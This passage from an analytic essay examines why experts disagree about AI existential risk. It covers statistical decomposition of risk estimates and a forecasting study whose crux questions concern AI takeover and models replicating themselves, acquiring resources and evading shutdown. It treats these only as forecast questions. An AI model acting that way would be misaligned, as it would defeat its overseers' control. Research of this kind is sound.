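A simplified calculation shows why the network cannot settle this. Suppose that every respondent either agrees or disagrees with each statement. Half are "tool" people, who have a 75% chance of agreeing with any statement of the tool view, and half are "agent" people, who have a 25% chance. Any two such statements will then have a correlation of 0.25, the level at which Field draws a line between them. Now suppose that there are no types and that each person has their own chance of agreeing with these statements, with the chances spread evenly across people from about 7% to about 93%. The correlation is again 0.25.

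The two populations differ mainly in how many people agree with about half the statements. With nine statements of this kind, about 17 of 111 people in the two-type population would agree with four or five, compared with about 26 in the population on a scale. That difference is only about twice the ordinary chance variation in a sample of this size. Real answers would be harder to interpret because some statements are better indicators of a person's outlook than others.

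Statisticians have separate models for the two possibilities. In a latent-class model, each person belongs to one of a few unobserved classes, and the analyst estimates each class's size and its members' chance of agreeing with each statement. If the classes explain all the correlation, one answer no longer helps to predict another once the analyst knows the person's class. In a factor model, each person has a position on one or more continuous scales, and the chance of agreeing with a statement rises or falls steadily along them. Field reports neither model, but an analyst could fit both to some of the respondents, ideally from a sample of several hundred, and check which better predicts the answers of the rest.

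A factor model might also yield more than one scale. Safety researchers were more likely than academics to think that existing methods can produce AGI, and they were also more worried about the result. But some experts might expect very powerful AI soon and think it will be easy to control, while others might think it is far off but dangerous. One scale could measure how much a person expects from AI, and another how controllable they think it will be. Views on takeoff speed would probably belong mostly to the first.

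Whether experts belong to types or fall along a scale affects how they change their minds. If they belong to types, someone who changes sides should change many beliefs at once, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect to do if they turn out to be wrong. On a scale, people can move a little at a time, for example by changing Steinhardt's weights from 5:1 to 4:1. His ratios suggest a scale, although he thinks many people are near its ends.

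### When a worldview explains something

Critics can object that "worldview" is only a label for correlations that nobody has explained yet. In Field's clusters, for example, someone who thinks that people overstate catastrophic risks will naturally be less inclined to agree that researchers should be concerned about them, because the two statements are nearly opposites. Calling both answers part of a worldview adds little. If worrying about AI is part of what puts a person in the "agent" cluster, it would be circular to say that she worries because she has the "agent" worldview.

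*AI as Normal Technology* is open to a version of this objection. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical post, notes the paper's stated goal of presenting a worldview. The post accepts some of the paper's points, such as the slow spread of AI in safety-critical fields, but disputes its conclusions about AI's impact. A reader can weigh these points one by one without adopting or rejecting a worldview. If each point has its own evidence, calling them a worldview adds nothing and may make disagreements look more permanent than they are.

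Defenders can reply that a label is useful if it predicts answers to new questions. Doctors name a syndrome before they know its cause because the name helps them predict which symptoms will come next. Similarly, an analyst could place experts on Field's scale using their responses to some of his statements, then ask them something else, such as how much an experiment on today's chatbots reveals about superintelligence. If a person's position on the scale predicted the new answer better than any single earlier answer did, the worldview would explain something that the separate beliefs do not.

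A more demanding test would use a subject other than AI. If people differ in how far they trust long theoretical arguments, those who distrust such arguments about AI should also distrust them about, say, engineered pandemics or the collapse of ecosystems. If they distrust them only about AI, the worldview is probably just a set of opinions about AI. The syndrome defence needs only that a person's approach predicts her opinions, and whether that approach also predicts the world well is a separate question. A commenter raised it under *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, another post in Steinhardt's series, by asking whether the philosophical approach had ever made better predictions than the engineering one. Steinhardt answered that each has its strengths, and that machine learning researchers should move from about 95% empiricism towards an even split.

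A researcher could apply the same test to takeoff speed by adding Cotra's question about the pace of progress, and a request for a risk estimate, to Field's survey. If people who expected faster progress gave much higher estimates than others at the same point on the scale, expected speed would matter beyond the outlook that comes with it. If the estimates were about the same, expected speed would add little to what the scale already predicts.

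## Why the share credited to takeoff speed depends on how it is calculated

Even that test would not give a single figure for how much of the gap between a pessimist and a moderate is due to takeoff speed, because the figure depends on the analyst's choices. An invented example shows this for two people who state their beliefs exactly and disagree about only two probabilities.

### An invented pessimist and moderate

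A pessimist and a moderate each estimate the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They consider whether takeoff will be fast (less than a year, measured by capability) and whether good behaviour learned in training will carry over to new situations.

The pessimist assigns an 80% chance to a fast takeoff and a 90% chance that trained behaviour will fail to carry over. The moderate assigns 20% and 30%. Each treats the two questions as independent, so the probability of any combination of answers is the product of the two answers' probabilities. They agree on how dangerous each combination would be.

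| Takeoff | Trained behaviour | Risk of catastrophe | Pessimist's probability | Moderate's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Carries over | 2% | 2% | 56% |
| Fast | Carries over | 10% | 8% | 14% |
| Slow | Fails | 20% | 18% | 24% |
| Fast | Fails | 90% | 72% | 6% |

Multiplying each risk by its probability and adding the results gives 69.2% for the pessimist and 12.7% for the moderate, a gap of 56.5 percentage points. The last row contributes 64.8 points to the pessimist's total and 5.4 to the moderate's.

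### Changing takeoff speed first or last

An analyst can calculate takeoff speed's share of the gap by giving the moderate the pessimist's belief about takeoff speed and leaving her belief about generalization unchanged. Her estimate then rises from 12.7% to 28.7%, so this method attributes 16.0 points, or 28% of the gap, to takeoff speed and the rest to generalization.

The analyst could equally well change the moderate's belief about generalization first. Her estimate then rises to 31.0%, and when she also adopts the pessimist's belief about takeoff it rises to 69.2%. In this order, takeoff speed accounts for 38.3 points, or 68% of the gap. Both calculations are correct and use the same beliefs.

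The share credited to takeoff speed depends on the order in which the moderate adopts the pessimist's beliefs, because a fast takeoff adds more risk when trained behaviour is more likely to fail. With her 30% probability of failure, the risk is 7.4% in a slow takeoff and 34% in a fast one, a difference of 26.6 points. With his 90%, the risks are 18.2% and 82%, a difference of 63.8 points. Her probability of a fast takeoff rises by 60 points in either order, but each of those points adds more than twice as much to her estimate of the risk if she has already adopted his view of generalization.

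Statisticians call this an interaction. If the last risk in the table were 28% instead of 90%, there would be no interaction, because a fast takeoff would add eight points whether or not trained behaviour carried over. Takeoff speed would then account for 4.8 points whichever belief was changed first. With 90%, changing each belief on its own accounts for 16.0 and 18.2 points, and the remaining 22.3 appear only when both change.

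Economists met the same problem in studies of pay. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition splits a wage gap, such as the one between men and women, into a part due to differences in characteristics like education and a part due to differences in how much each group is paid for those characteristics. In the example, belief in a fast takeoff corresponds to education, and the risk that a fast takeoff adds corresponds to the extra pay that education brings.

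One version of the method reports the interaction separately, as Jann (2008) explains in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*. This shows the problem but doesn't remove it, because the result still depends on whose beliefs the analyst starts from. If the analyst starts from the moderate, the interaction adds 22.3 points that neither belief explains alone. If the analyst starts from the pessimist and changes each of his beliefs separately, takeoff speed accounts for 38.3 points and generalization for 40.6. Together they exceed the whole gap, so the analyst has to subtract the interaction.

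The choice of reference group can even reverse a conclusion. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, compared death rates among men and women in intensive care. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher. With women as the reference group, differences in age, vital signs and other measurements on admission explained 2.1 of those points. With men as the reference group, the same differences seemed to favour the men by 0.7 points, although this was too small to distinguish from zero.

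Such reversals were fairly common. Under ordinary linear regression, 27 of 139 subsets of the patients showed at least one change of sign, though only two of these were statistically significant at the 5% level. Replacing the regression with a more flexible, modern pretrained model increased these counts to 76 and 19.

Takeoff speed could behave the same way. Suppose that a slow takeoff has its own dangers, such as years of rivalry between states over the new technology, so that the risk if trained behaviour carries over is 10% in a slow takeoff and 2% in a fast one. The risks if it fails to carry over are unchanged. A third person thinks there is only a 5% chance of that failure and a 20% chance of a fast takeoff. If she adopted the pessimist's view of speed, her estimate of the risk would fall by about 2.5 points. If he adopted hers, his estimate would fall by about 37 points. Depending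 on whose view is changed, the analyst could conclude that their disagreement about speed slightly narrows the gap between them or that it causes most of it.

### Splitting the interaction

A popular way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all of them. Lloyd Shapley proposed this method in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members, and researchers now use it widely to explain the output of machine-learning models. Two beliefs have two possible orders, so takeoff speed's share is the average of 16.0 and 38.3, which is 27.1 points, or 48% of the gap. Generalization gets the other 29.4 points.

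Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* that the average is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total, the order in which the factors are listed doesn't affect them, a factor that never changes the outcome gets a share of zero, and each factor's share of a combined outcome is the sum of its shares of the parts. In their worked example, the rule splits an interaction between two factors equally. Takeoff speed likewise gets its own 16.0 points plus half of the 22.3-point interaction.

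The even split is a reasonable convention that follows from the second condition, which treats the factors alike. It doesn't measure how much of the interaction each factor caused. If a vault opens only when two people turn their keys together, they might fairly share a reward equally, but that wouldn't mean each key opened half of the vault. Dividing the interaction in proportion to what each belief does alone would give takeoff speed 47%, which is close to 48% only because the two separate effects happen to be similar here.

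The average also hides how much the share changes with the order. An analyst would also report 48% if takeoff speed accounted for 27.1 points in both orders, and the figure would then mean much more. Quintero and colleagues object similarly to averaging the results for two reference groups. A small positive average can come from two small positive numbers or from two large numbers with opposite signs, and a reader can't tell which.

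The result also depends on how the analyst lists the beliefs. Suppose she splits the belief about generalization into two steps: training fails to instil the intended goals, and developers fail to notice in time. The moderate gives these 50% and 60%, which multiply to 30%, and the pessimist gives them 90% and 100%. Neither person's overall estimate has changed, but takeoff speed is now one of three beliefs, and its Shapley share falls from 48% to 46%. Guillermo Owen's extension of the method treats the two steps as a group and brings the share back to 48%. The analyst still has to decide which beliefs form a group, which is hard if she doesn't know whether, for example, agency is part of someone's view of generalization or a separate premise.

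### Points, odds and multiples

So far the analysis has measured the gap in percentage points, but people also compare risks by odds or by ratio. Changing the measure changes the shares, even though the two estimates stay at 12.7% and 69.2%. The table shows takeoff speed's share on four measures. The last three use logarithms, which turn successive multiplications into amounts that add up to the whole gap.

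| How the analyst measures the gap | Takeoff changed first | Takeoff changed last |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of risk | 28% | 68% |
| Odds of catastrophe | 37% | 59% |
| Ratio between the two risks | 48% | 48% |
| Ratio between the two chances of avoiding catastrophe | 19% | 78% |

The third row hardly depends on the order. The pessimist's view of takeoff multiplies the moderate's risk estimate by about 2.25 if she adopts it first and by about 2.24 if she adopts it last. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises together, so the factor for each premise is exactly the same in any order.

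The 48% figure is no more the true share than the figures in the other rows. The same beliefs give the widest range when the analyst looks at the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which falls from 87.3% to 30.8%. That is a natural measure for people who think about how many things must go right. A funder who wants to know how much risk a project would remove should use percentage points. Odds are convenient for someone tracking evidence, since a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever they were before. The purpose of the calculation can therefore justify one measure over another, but anyone who claims that "half the disagreement is about takeoff" needs to say which measure they used.

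### Learning that takeoff will be fast

Both people in the example treat takeoff speed and generalization as independent, which few people would do. Suppose the moderate thinks trained behaviour has a 70% chance of failing if takeoff is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. Her overall probabilities are still 20% for a fast takeoff and 30% for failure.

Her estimate of the risk nevertheless rises from 12.7% to 17.7%. She now thinks the two dangers tend to occur together, so she gives the worst combination a 14% chance, up from 6%. The extra five points come from the link between her beliefs, which a survey that asked only for the two probabilities would miss.

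If she learns that takeoff will be fast, she will think that trained behaviour has a 70% chance of failing, and her estimate will rise to 66%. If an interviewer instead asks her to imagine a fast takeoff but keep her belief about failure at 30%, she will say 34%. Both answers are correct. The first is what she would believe after learning that takeoff will be fast, and the second shows the effect of changing only her belief about takeoff speed.

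This difference also affects how much of the disagreement is attributed to takeoff speed. The gap between the pessimist and the moderate is now 51.6 points. If the moderate adopts the pessimist's 80% probability of a fast takeoff and lets her probability of failure change with it, that probability rises to 60% and her risk estimate rises to 53.9%, which closes 70% of the gap. If she keeps her probability of failure at 30% regardless of takeoff speed, her estimate rises only to 28.7%, which closes 21%.

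Researchers who explain machine-learning models have argued about the same choice. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, describe a program that outputs the first of its two inputs, which are always both zero or both one. If the analyst lets each input carry information about the other, the Shapley method gives half the credit to the second input, although the program ignores it. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the analyst should set one input and leave the others at their usual mix of values. By that standard, if a person's risk estimate depended only on generalization, takeoff speed would get no credit, however strongly the two beliefs were correlated.

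Their argument is strong for a computer program, since anyone can enter any inputs. A person's beliefs are harder to change one at a time, and some combinations make no sense. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the example of a model that uses age and whether someone has a driving licence, where changing only one can produce a child with a licence. Similarly, someone might be unable to imagine a ten-day takeoff in which developers still complete several rounds of testing and correction. An answer that holds her other beliefs fixed describes a world she thinks is impossible.

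Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two approaches agree only when the variables are independent. They add that every method of this kind depends on assumptions, which analysts should report with the result. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a version that uses what is known about how the variables affect one another. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that repairs to the method bring further complications, such as the need for causal reasoning. This need is awkward here because people who ask how much takeoff speed explains often want to learn which beliefs cause which.

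The moderate may link the two beliefs because she thinks a fast takeoff would cause failure by leaving developers no time to correct their systems. Or she may think, as Byrnes does, that a simple core of intelligence would make takeoff fast and alignment hard. In both cases, learning that takeoff will be fast raises her estimate to 66%.

The two explanations lead to different estimates of risk if governments then agree to slow the takeoff. If speed causes failure, the chance of failure falls back to 20% and the total risk to 5.6%. If a simple core causes both speed and failure, the agreement doesn't change the core, so the chance of failure stays at 70% and the total risk falls only to 14.6%. The slowdown helps a great deal either way, but in the second case the remaining risk is more than twice as high, and she would still want alignment research.

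### Correlated answers in a survey

Most surveys don't ask for conditional probabilities. An analyst would more likely collect risk estimates along with ratings of how fast people expect takeoff to be and how likely they think trained behaviour is to fail. She would then fit a regression to measure how much the risk estimate changes with one rating while the other stays the same.

If the two ratings are closely correlated, the survey contains few people whose answers bear on that question, because almost everyone who expects a fast takeoff also expects failure. *Regression with Highly Correlated Predictors* (Gregorich, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard formula for the loss of precision. Correlation between predictors multiplies the variance of a coefficient by 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of variation in one predictor that the others explain. For two predictors with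 a correlation of 0.9, R² is 0.81 and the variance is about 5.3 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in a coefficient, is the square root of the variance, so it is about 2.3 times as large. A survey of 500 people would therefore measure the separate effect of takeoff speed about as precisely as a survey of 95 in which the two beliefs were unrelated.

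The 0.9 correlation is hypothetical. A correlation of 0.25, Field's threshold for drawing lines in his network, increases the standard error by only about 3%. But answers to single survey questions are noisy, which makes the beliefs behind them look less closely related than they are. Psychologists measure this noise by reliability, the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. If two beliefs have a correlation of 0.9 and each question has a reliability of 0.4, the correlation between the answers will be only 0.36.

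The order in which variables are entered matters in surveys as well. Suppose ratings of takeoff speed and generalization each have a correlation of 0.7 with people's risk estimates and 0.9 with each other. Takeoff speed alone explains 49% of the variation in risk estimates, and the two ratings together explain about 52%. If the analyst enters generalization first, takeoff speed therefore adds less than 3 percentage points. In *When Do Covariates Matter?*, Gelbach (2016) warns economists against adding variables one at a time and interpreting the change at each step, because the results depend on the order when the variables are correlated.

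Shapley averaging would assign about 26% to each rating. *Feature Importance* (2023) accepts that the method spreads credit among correlated variables, but calls it debatable whether this solves the problem. A variable can receive a large share even if it has no effect of its own. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) argues that when several variables are perfectly correlated, estimating the importance of one of them should be impossible. If everyone who expected a fast takeoff also expected trained behaviour to fail, and nobody else did, no calculation on their answers could separate the effects of the two beliefs.

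Some analysts deal with correlated variables by dropping one. Gregorich and colleagues advise against this when the aim is to explain an outcome, because the remaining variable's coefficient can include the effect of the missing one. In data on patients with COVID-19, they compared two chest-scan measurements with a correlation of 0.76. One seemed to predict severe illness on its own, but its coefficient fell by 102%, to just past zero, once they added the other. The usual diagnostic checks had found nothing wrong. A survey that asked about takeoff speed but not generalization could make speed look important in the same way.

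### A belief that nobody measured

Takeoff speed can even look like a cause when it has no effect. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) use the familiar example of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. An analyst who doesn't know the temperature might conclude that ice cream sales cause the deaths.

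A belief in a simple core of intelligence could lead people both to expect a fast takeoff and to be pessimistic about alignment. If the survey doesn't measure this belief, the regression may attribute the belief's effect to takeoff speed.

Asking about the core helps less if the question measures it badly. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated ice cream sales and deaths over 120 summer days, and replaced the recorded temperature with people's ratings of how hot it felt. The ratings had a reliability of 0.4, which is typical of a single question in psychology. The correlation between ice cream sales and deaths was 0.49 before any adjustment and 0.33 after adjusting for the ratings, but it disappeared after adjusting for the real temperature. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, the correlation was still statistically significant after adjusting for the ratings 92% of the time.

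For beliefs about AI, suppose that belief in the core has a correlation of 0.8 with both expected speed and the risk estimate, and that speed has no effect of its own. Speed and risk will then have a correlation of 0.64. Adjusting for one question about the core, again with a reliability of 0.4, lowers this only to 0.52. An analyst might well report that takeoff speed matters even after accounting for people's views on intelligence.

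A larger sample would make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer, because it would make the leftover correlation easier to distinguish from chance. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend models that allow for measurement error. A survey could provide the data these models need by asking several questions about each belief, including beliefs about what intelligence is. Its designers would still have to guess correctly which beliefs to ask about.

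The Oaxaca–Blinder method, which compares two groups, has the same weakness. Jann notes that people often read the unexplained part of a wage gap as discrimination, although it also includes the effect of everything the researchers did not measure. If takeoff speed explained 40% of the gap between pessimists and moderates, an analyst could not assume that generalization explained the other 60%. The rest might come from views about institutions, or from a broader idea of what counts as a catastrophe.

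### What an analyst can still report

None of these problems affects the size of the gap. If the pessimist says 69.2% and the moderate says 12.7% for the same outcome by the same date, they are 56.5 points apart.

The analyst can also report a range. In the original example, takeoff speed accounts for 28% to 68% of the gap, measured in percentage points, depending on which belief changes first. Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting both directions for similar reasons. Because the range comes from the order of the changes and is not a margin of error, collecting more data will not narrow it. With takeoff speed and all four companion beliefs, there are 120 possible orders, and the highest and lowest shares need not come from changing speed first or last.

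Asking how someone's estimate would change if they changed one belief is often more useful than calculating a share. If the moderate adopted only the pessimist's view of takeoff, her estimate would be 28.7%, so she would still be a moderate. If the pessimist adopted only her view of takeoff, his estimate would fall to 31.0%, and he would no longer think catastrophe more likely than not. Exchanging their views on generalization instead gives almost the same results. On whether catastrophe is more likely than not, each belief is therefore a crux for the pessimist, but neither alone is a crux for the moderate. This asymmetry doesn't depend on how the interaction is divided, and it could help someone decide what the two should debate. Evidence for a slow takeoff could change his conclusion, but evidence for a fast one would not change hers unless it also affected her view of generalization.

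To answer such questions for real people, an interviewer would need seven numbers from each person. Four are the risks in the table, and the other three fix the probabilities of its four combinations, including any correlation between the two beliefs. The interviewer needs the four risks because people may disagree about those too. Suppose the moderate puts the risk in the worst combination at 60%, while the pessimist puts it at 90%. Her overall estimate would be less than two points lower than if she agreed with him, because she thinks that combination is unlikely, so the disagreement would be easy to overlook. But if she then adopted both of his beliefs, her estimate would reach only 47.6%.

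The interviewer also has to say whether the person should keep her other beliefs fixed when she imagines a fast takeoff. The moderate with linked beliefs could answer 34% or 66%, depending on the instruction. If she may change her other beliefs, the interviewer must also say what made takeoff fast, because she would learn less about alignment from a larger supply of chips than from a new learning method.

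## What structured debates and argument analysis found

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, a debate in which opponents also work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the paper in 2025.

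### Eight weeks of debate

The institute recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested many of these researchers.

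Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. In these calls they had to summarise each other's views and suggest cruxes.

All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, narrowly defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI systems permanently ruled billions of people would not count, though many researchers would call it a catastrophe. One concerned participant lowered his forecast because he now thought some of the danger lay in a takeover that people would survive.

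The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments were not the main reason. Three of the six cited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. One of these went from 60% to 30%, largely because his view of institutions had changed. For example, he thought a slowdown in AI research had become more likely.

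Misunderstanding does not explain why the groups stayed so far apart. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other group's best arguments much as that group would have.

### What the institute measured

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, and the institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before 2030. Participants estimated the probability of each event and the risk if it happened. The analysts used those two answers and each participant's overall risk estimate to calculate the participant's estimate if the event did not happen.

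*Value of information* measures how much a person expects the answer to a question to change her estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If the event happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two figures average 25%. The average has to match her current estimate, because if she expected the answer to raise it on balance, she should raise it now.

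The measure uses logarithms, so a change from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than one from 15% to 18%. The analysts then compare the result with the value of an oracle who could say for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The question in the example is worth about 5% as much as the oracle's answer. Measured in percentage points, it would be worth 20% as much, because it would move the participant's estimate by 7.5 points on average, compared with 37.5 for the oracle.

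About half of the concerned participants had at least one question that was worth at least 5% as much to them as the oracle's answer. The corresponding figure for the sceptics was nearly 10%, but they had much less uncertainty to remove.

*Value of discrimination* measures how much two people can expect the answer to a question to reduce their disagreement. The question that scored highest was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory.

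Rosenberg and colleagues work through the calculation for a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael. Blake puts the risk at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR finds these abilities, Yael's estimate will rise to 30.5% and Blake's will hardly change, so the gap will widen to about 30 points. If METR doesn't find them, Yael's will fall to 19.4% and the gap will narrow to about 19 points. Yael gives the finding a 31.5% chance and Blake 15%, which the analysts combine into 22%. They report an expected gap of 21.48 points, about 5% smaller than before. (Weighting the two rounded gaps directly gives about 21.7, so they probably applied the 5% from their logarithmic measure to the original gap.)

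The narrowing comes almost entirely from Yael, and only if METR finds nothing. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if METR did find these abilities, but the median sceptic gave that finding only a 1% chance.

The 5% is a forecast of how much one piece of evidence will narrow the disagreement by 2030, not the share of the disagreement that this belief explains. Very confident people expect any evidence to change their minds little. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, for example, cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%. A belief could therefore explain most of a disagreement and still score poorly if nobody expects to learn much about it in the next few years.

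### The questions closest to takeoff speed

Rosenberg and colleagues also describe a hypothetical pair, Alice and Bob, whose disagreement comes down to a single question. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both put it at 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and below 1% otherwise, but Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. The growth question scores 99% of the highest possible value of discrimination. If takeoff speed explained all of a disagreement between two people, their answers should look like this.

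Several of the institute's real questions were about something close to takeoff speed, and the answers look very different. The table shows each group's median answers, with the METR question for comparison.

| Event | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Concerned: risk if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Sceptics: risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
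| By 2030, the computing power needed to match the best AI on a leading benchmark falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% | 32% | 23.1% | 2% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| By 2030, an AI system creates and deploys new AI software by itself | 10% | 30% | 20.7% | 2% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| By 2070, economic growth exceeds 15% in a single year | 43% | 26% | 19.8% | 2% | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| By the end of 2030, METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities described above | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% |

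The concerned group thought rapid progress much more likely. But even if the hundredfold fall happened, the two groups' estimates would still be about a hundred times apart, at 32% and 0.30%.

Swapping the two groups' beliefs, as in the worked example of the pessimist and the moderate, suggests that these questions explain little of the disagreement. If the concerned group adopted the sceptics' 2% for the hundredfold fall, its estimate would drop by about 1.2 points. If the sceptics adopted the concerned group's 15%, theirs would rise by 0.03 points. Swapping answers to the growth question would move the two estimates by 2.6 and 0.16 points respectively, at most about 12% of the gap between them. These figures are approximate, because the medians in a row can come from different people.

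The questions may understate the effect of takeoff speed. The one about a hundredfold fall by 2030 depends on timing as well as speed, so someone who expects a very rapid takeoff in 2040 would answer "no". The growth question has a different flaw. One concerned participant pointed out that if people live through a year of 15% growth, powerful AI probably exists and has not killed them, so he would lower his estimate to about 25%. Participants also spent only about ten minutes on most of the questions, though about an hour on those about growth and METR.

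The wording also left unclear whether participants should imagine that only the event was different or also update their other beliefs. Rosenberg and colleagues think most did the latter. If so, the sceptics' small changes are more striking, because their answers already include whatever else they would infer from rapid progress.

### Disagreement about the longer run

The groups differed much more about what would happen after 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four key differences: how long AI will take to far exceed people in all relevant domains, how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction, whether it will remain difficult for an advanced AI system to kill everyone, and how well society will respond to the dangers. These differences correspond closely to takeoff speed, agency, the power of physical technology, and institutions.

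Answers to two of the institute's questions suggest that time matters a great deal. The groups gave almost the same probability, 88% for the concerned and 90% for the sceptics, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the median date by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics. The centuries the sceptics expected between these two events fit Cotra's suspicion that unworried people accept an early AGI but expect a very slow takeoff.

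The question about displacing humans is only partly about speed. Someone who expects vastly superhuman AI next decade, but expects it to obey people, could also answer 2450. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked whether the question covered a world where people followed the advice of AI systems that truly served them. He proposed asking instead when AI would be as far ahead of people as people are ahead of field mice. The institute lists the sceptics' timeline to superintelligence as a subject for further research.

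One sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call James, said his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question covered the next few centuries. He thought it would take a long time to build AGI, then some time for a superintelligent system to become misaligned, and then a long time for it to try to kill everyone. This whole delay lowers his estimate for 2100, but only part of it is takeoff.

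The groups were also closer on a longer and broader question. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very unhappy. The sceptics spread this probability fairly evenly over the millennium, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100. If these answers are sincere forecasts, much of the gap in the original estimates is about timing. The thousand-year answers are probably much less reliable than those about 2030, though, because nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over such a long period. The outcomes also include harms from human misuse, which a sceptic about misaligned AI can easily expect.

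### Outlook and peers

Rosenberg and colleagues also found signs of differences in outlook. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the arrival of humans on new continents, which often led to the extinction of less intelligent species such as large mammals. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were useful for forecasting. Steinhardt's weights for current systems and thought experiments reflect much the same difference.

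One of the institute's questions shows how this affected the estimates. The institute asked how participants' estimates would change if, by 2030, most people who had studied the matter carefully agreed that some theoretical solution to alignment should work. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%, which left little room to fall. But the sceptics did respond to other kinds of evidence, and several of the events that would alarm them most were demonstrations of real harm, such as AI systems killing growing numbers of people on two separate occasions.

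Each group's most informative question before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether three of five named alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say by 2030 that their estimates had halved. The median concerned participant gave this a 20% chance and would lower their own estimate to 6% if it happened. The median sceptic's estimate would not change. The sceptics' best question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more in 2030.

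This could mean that people take their views from their community. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign that surprising new evidence had appeared. Either way, the question doesn't separate beliefs well. If Soares halved his estimate, a concerned participant might lower hers without knowing whether he had changed his mind about takeoff speed, generalization or governments.

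### Cruxes that may depend on one another

Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask for forecasts conditional on several events happening together. The institute acknowledges that the events are probably correlated. For example, if METR finds that AI systems seek power, it is more likely that AI can also write and deploy new AI. But the institute does not know how strong the correlations are, or how people would revise their estimates if several surprising events happened.

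Without these answers, nobody can add up the effects of the separate questions. Suppose either of two events alone would raise a person's estimate from 25% to 30%. If she thinks they are signs of the same underlying change, learning that both had happened might leave her at 30%. If she thinks each adds its own danger, she might go to 35%, and if she thinks they are dangerous mainly in combination, she might go to 60%. Her answers to the institute's questions would be the same in all three cases.

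The omission matters particularly for the sceptics' argument that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Asking them to suppose that the first three or four things had already gone wrong would have shown whether they had committed the multiple-stage fallacy.

A single event can be evidence about both how fast AI is advancing and how well institutions can respond. On the METR question, one concerned participant added ten points to a baseline of 35% because the finding would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Another would have been slightly less worried, because it would also show that evaluators were good enough to catch the problem by 2030. A third thought it would make a good policy response more likely but leave less time, and could not say how the two effects balanced.

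### Nine thousand pairs of arguments

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement about AI. The September 2026 version used language models to analyse interviews from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. The models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, then sorted the premises into claims about current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements.

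The models identified 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these pairs (82%) as inconsistent, meaning that one person could not consistently hold both conclusions.

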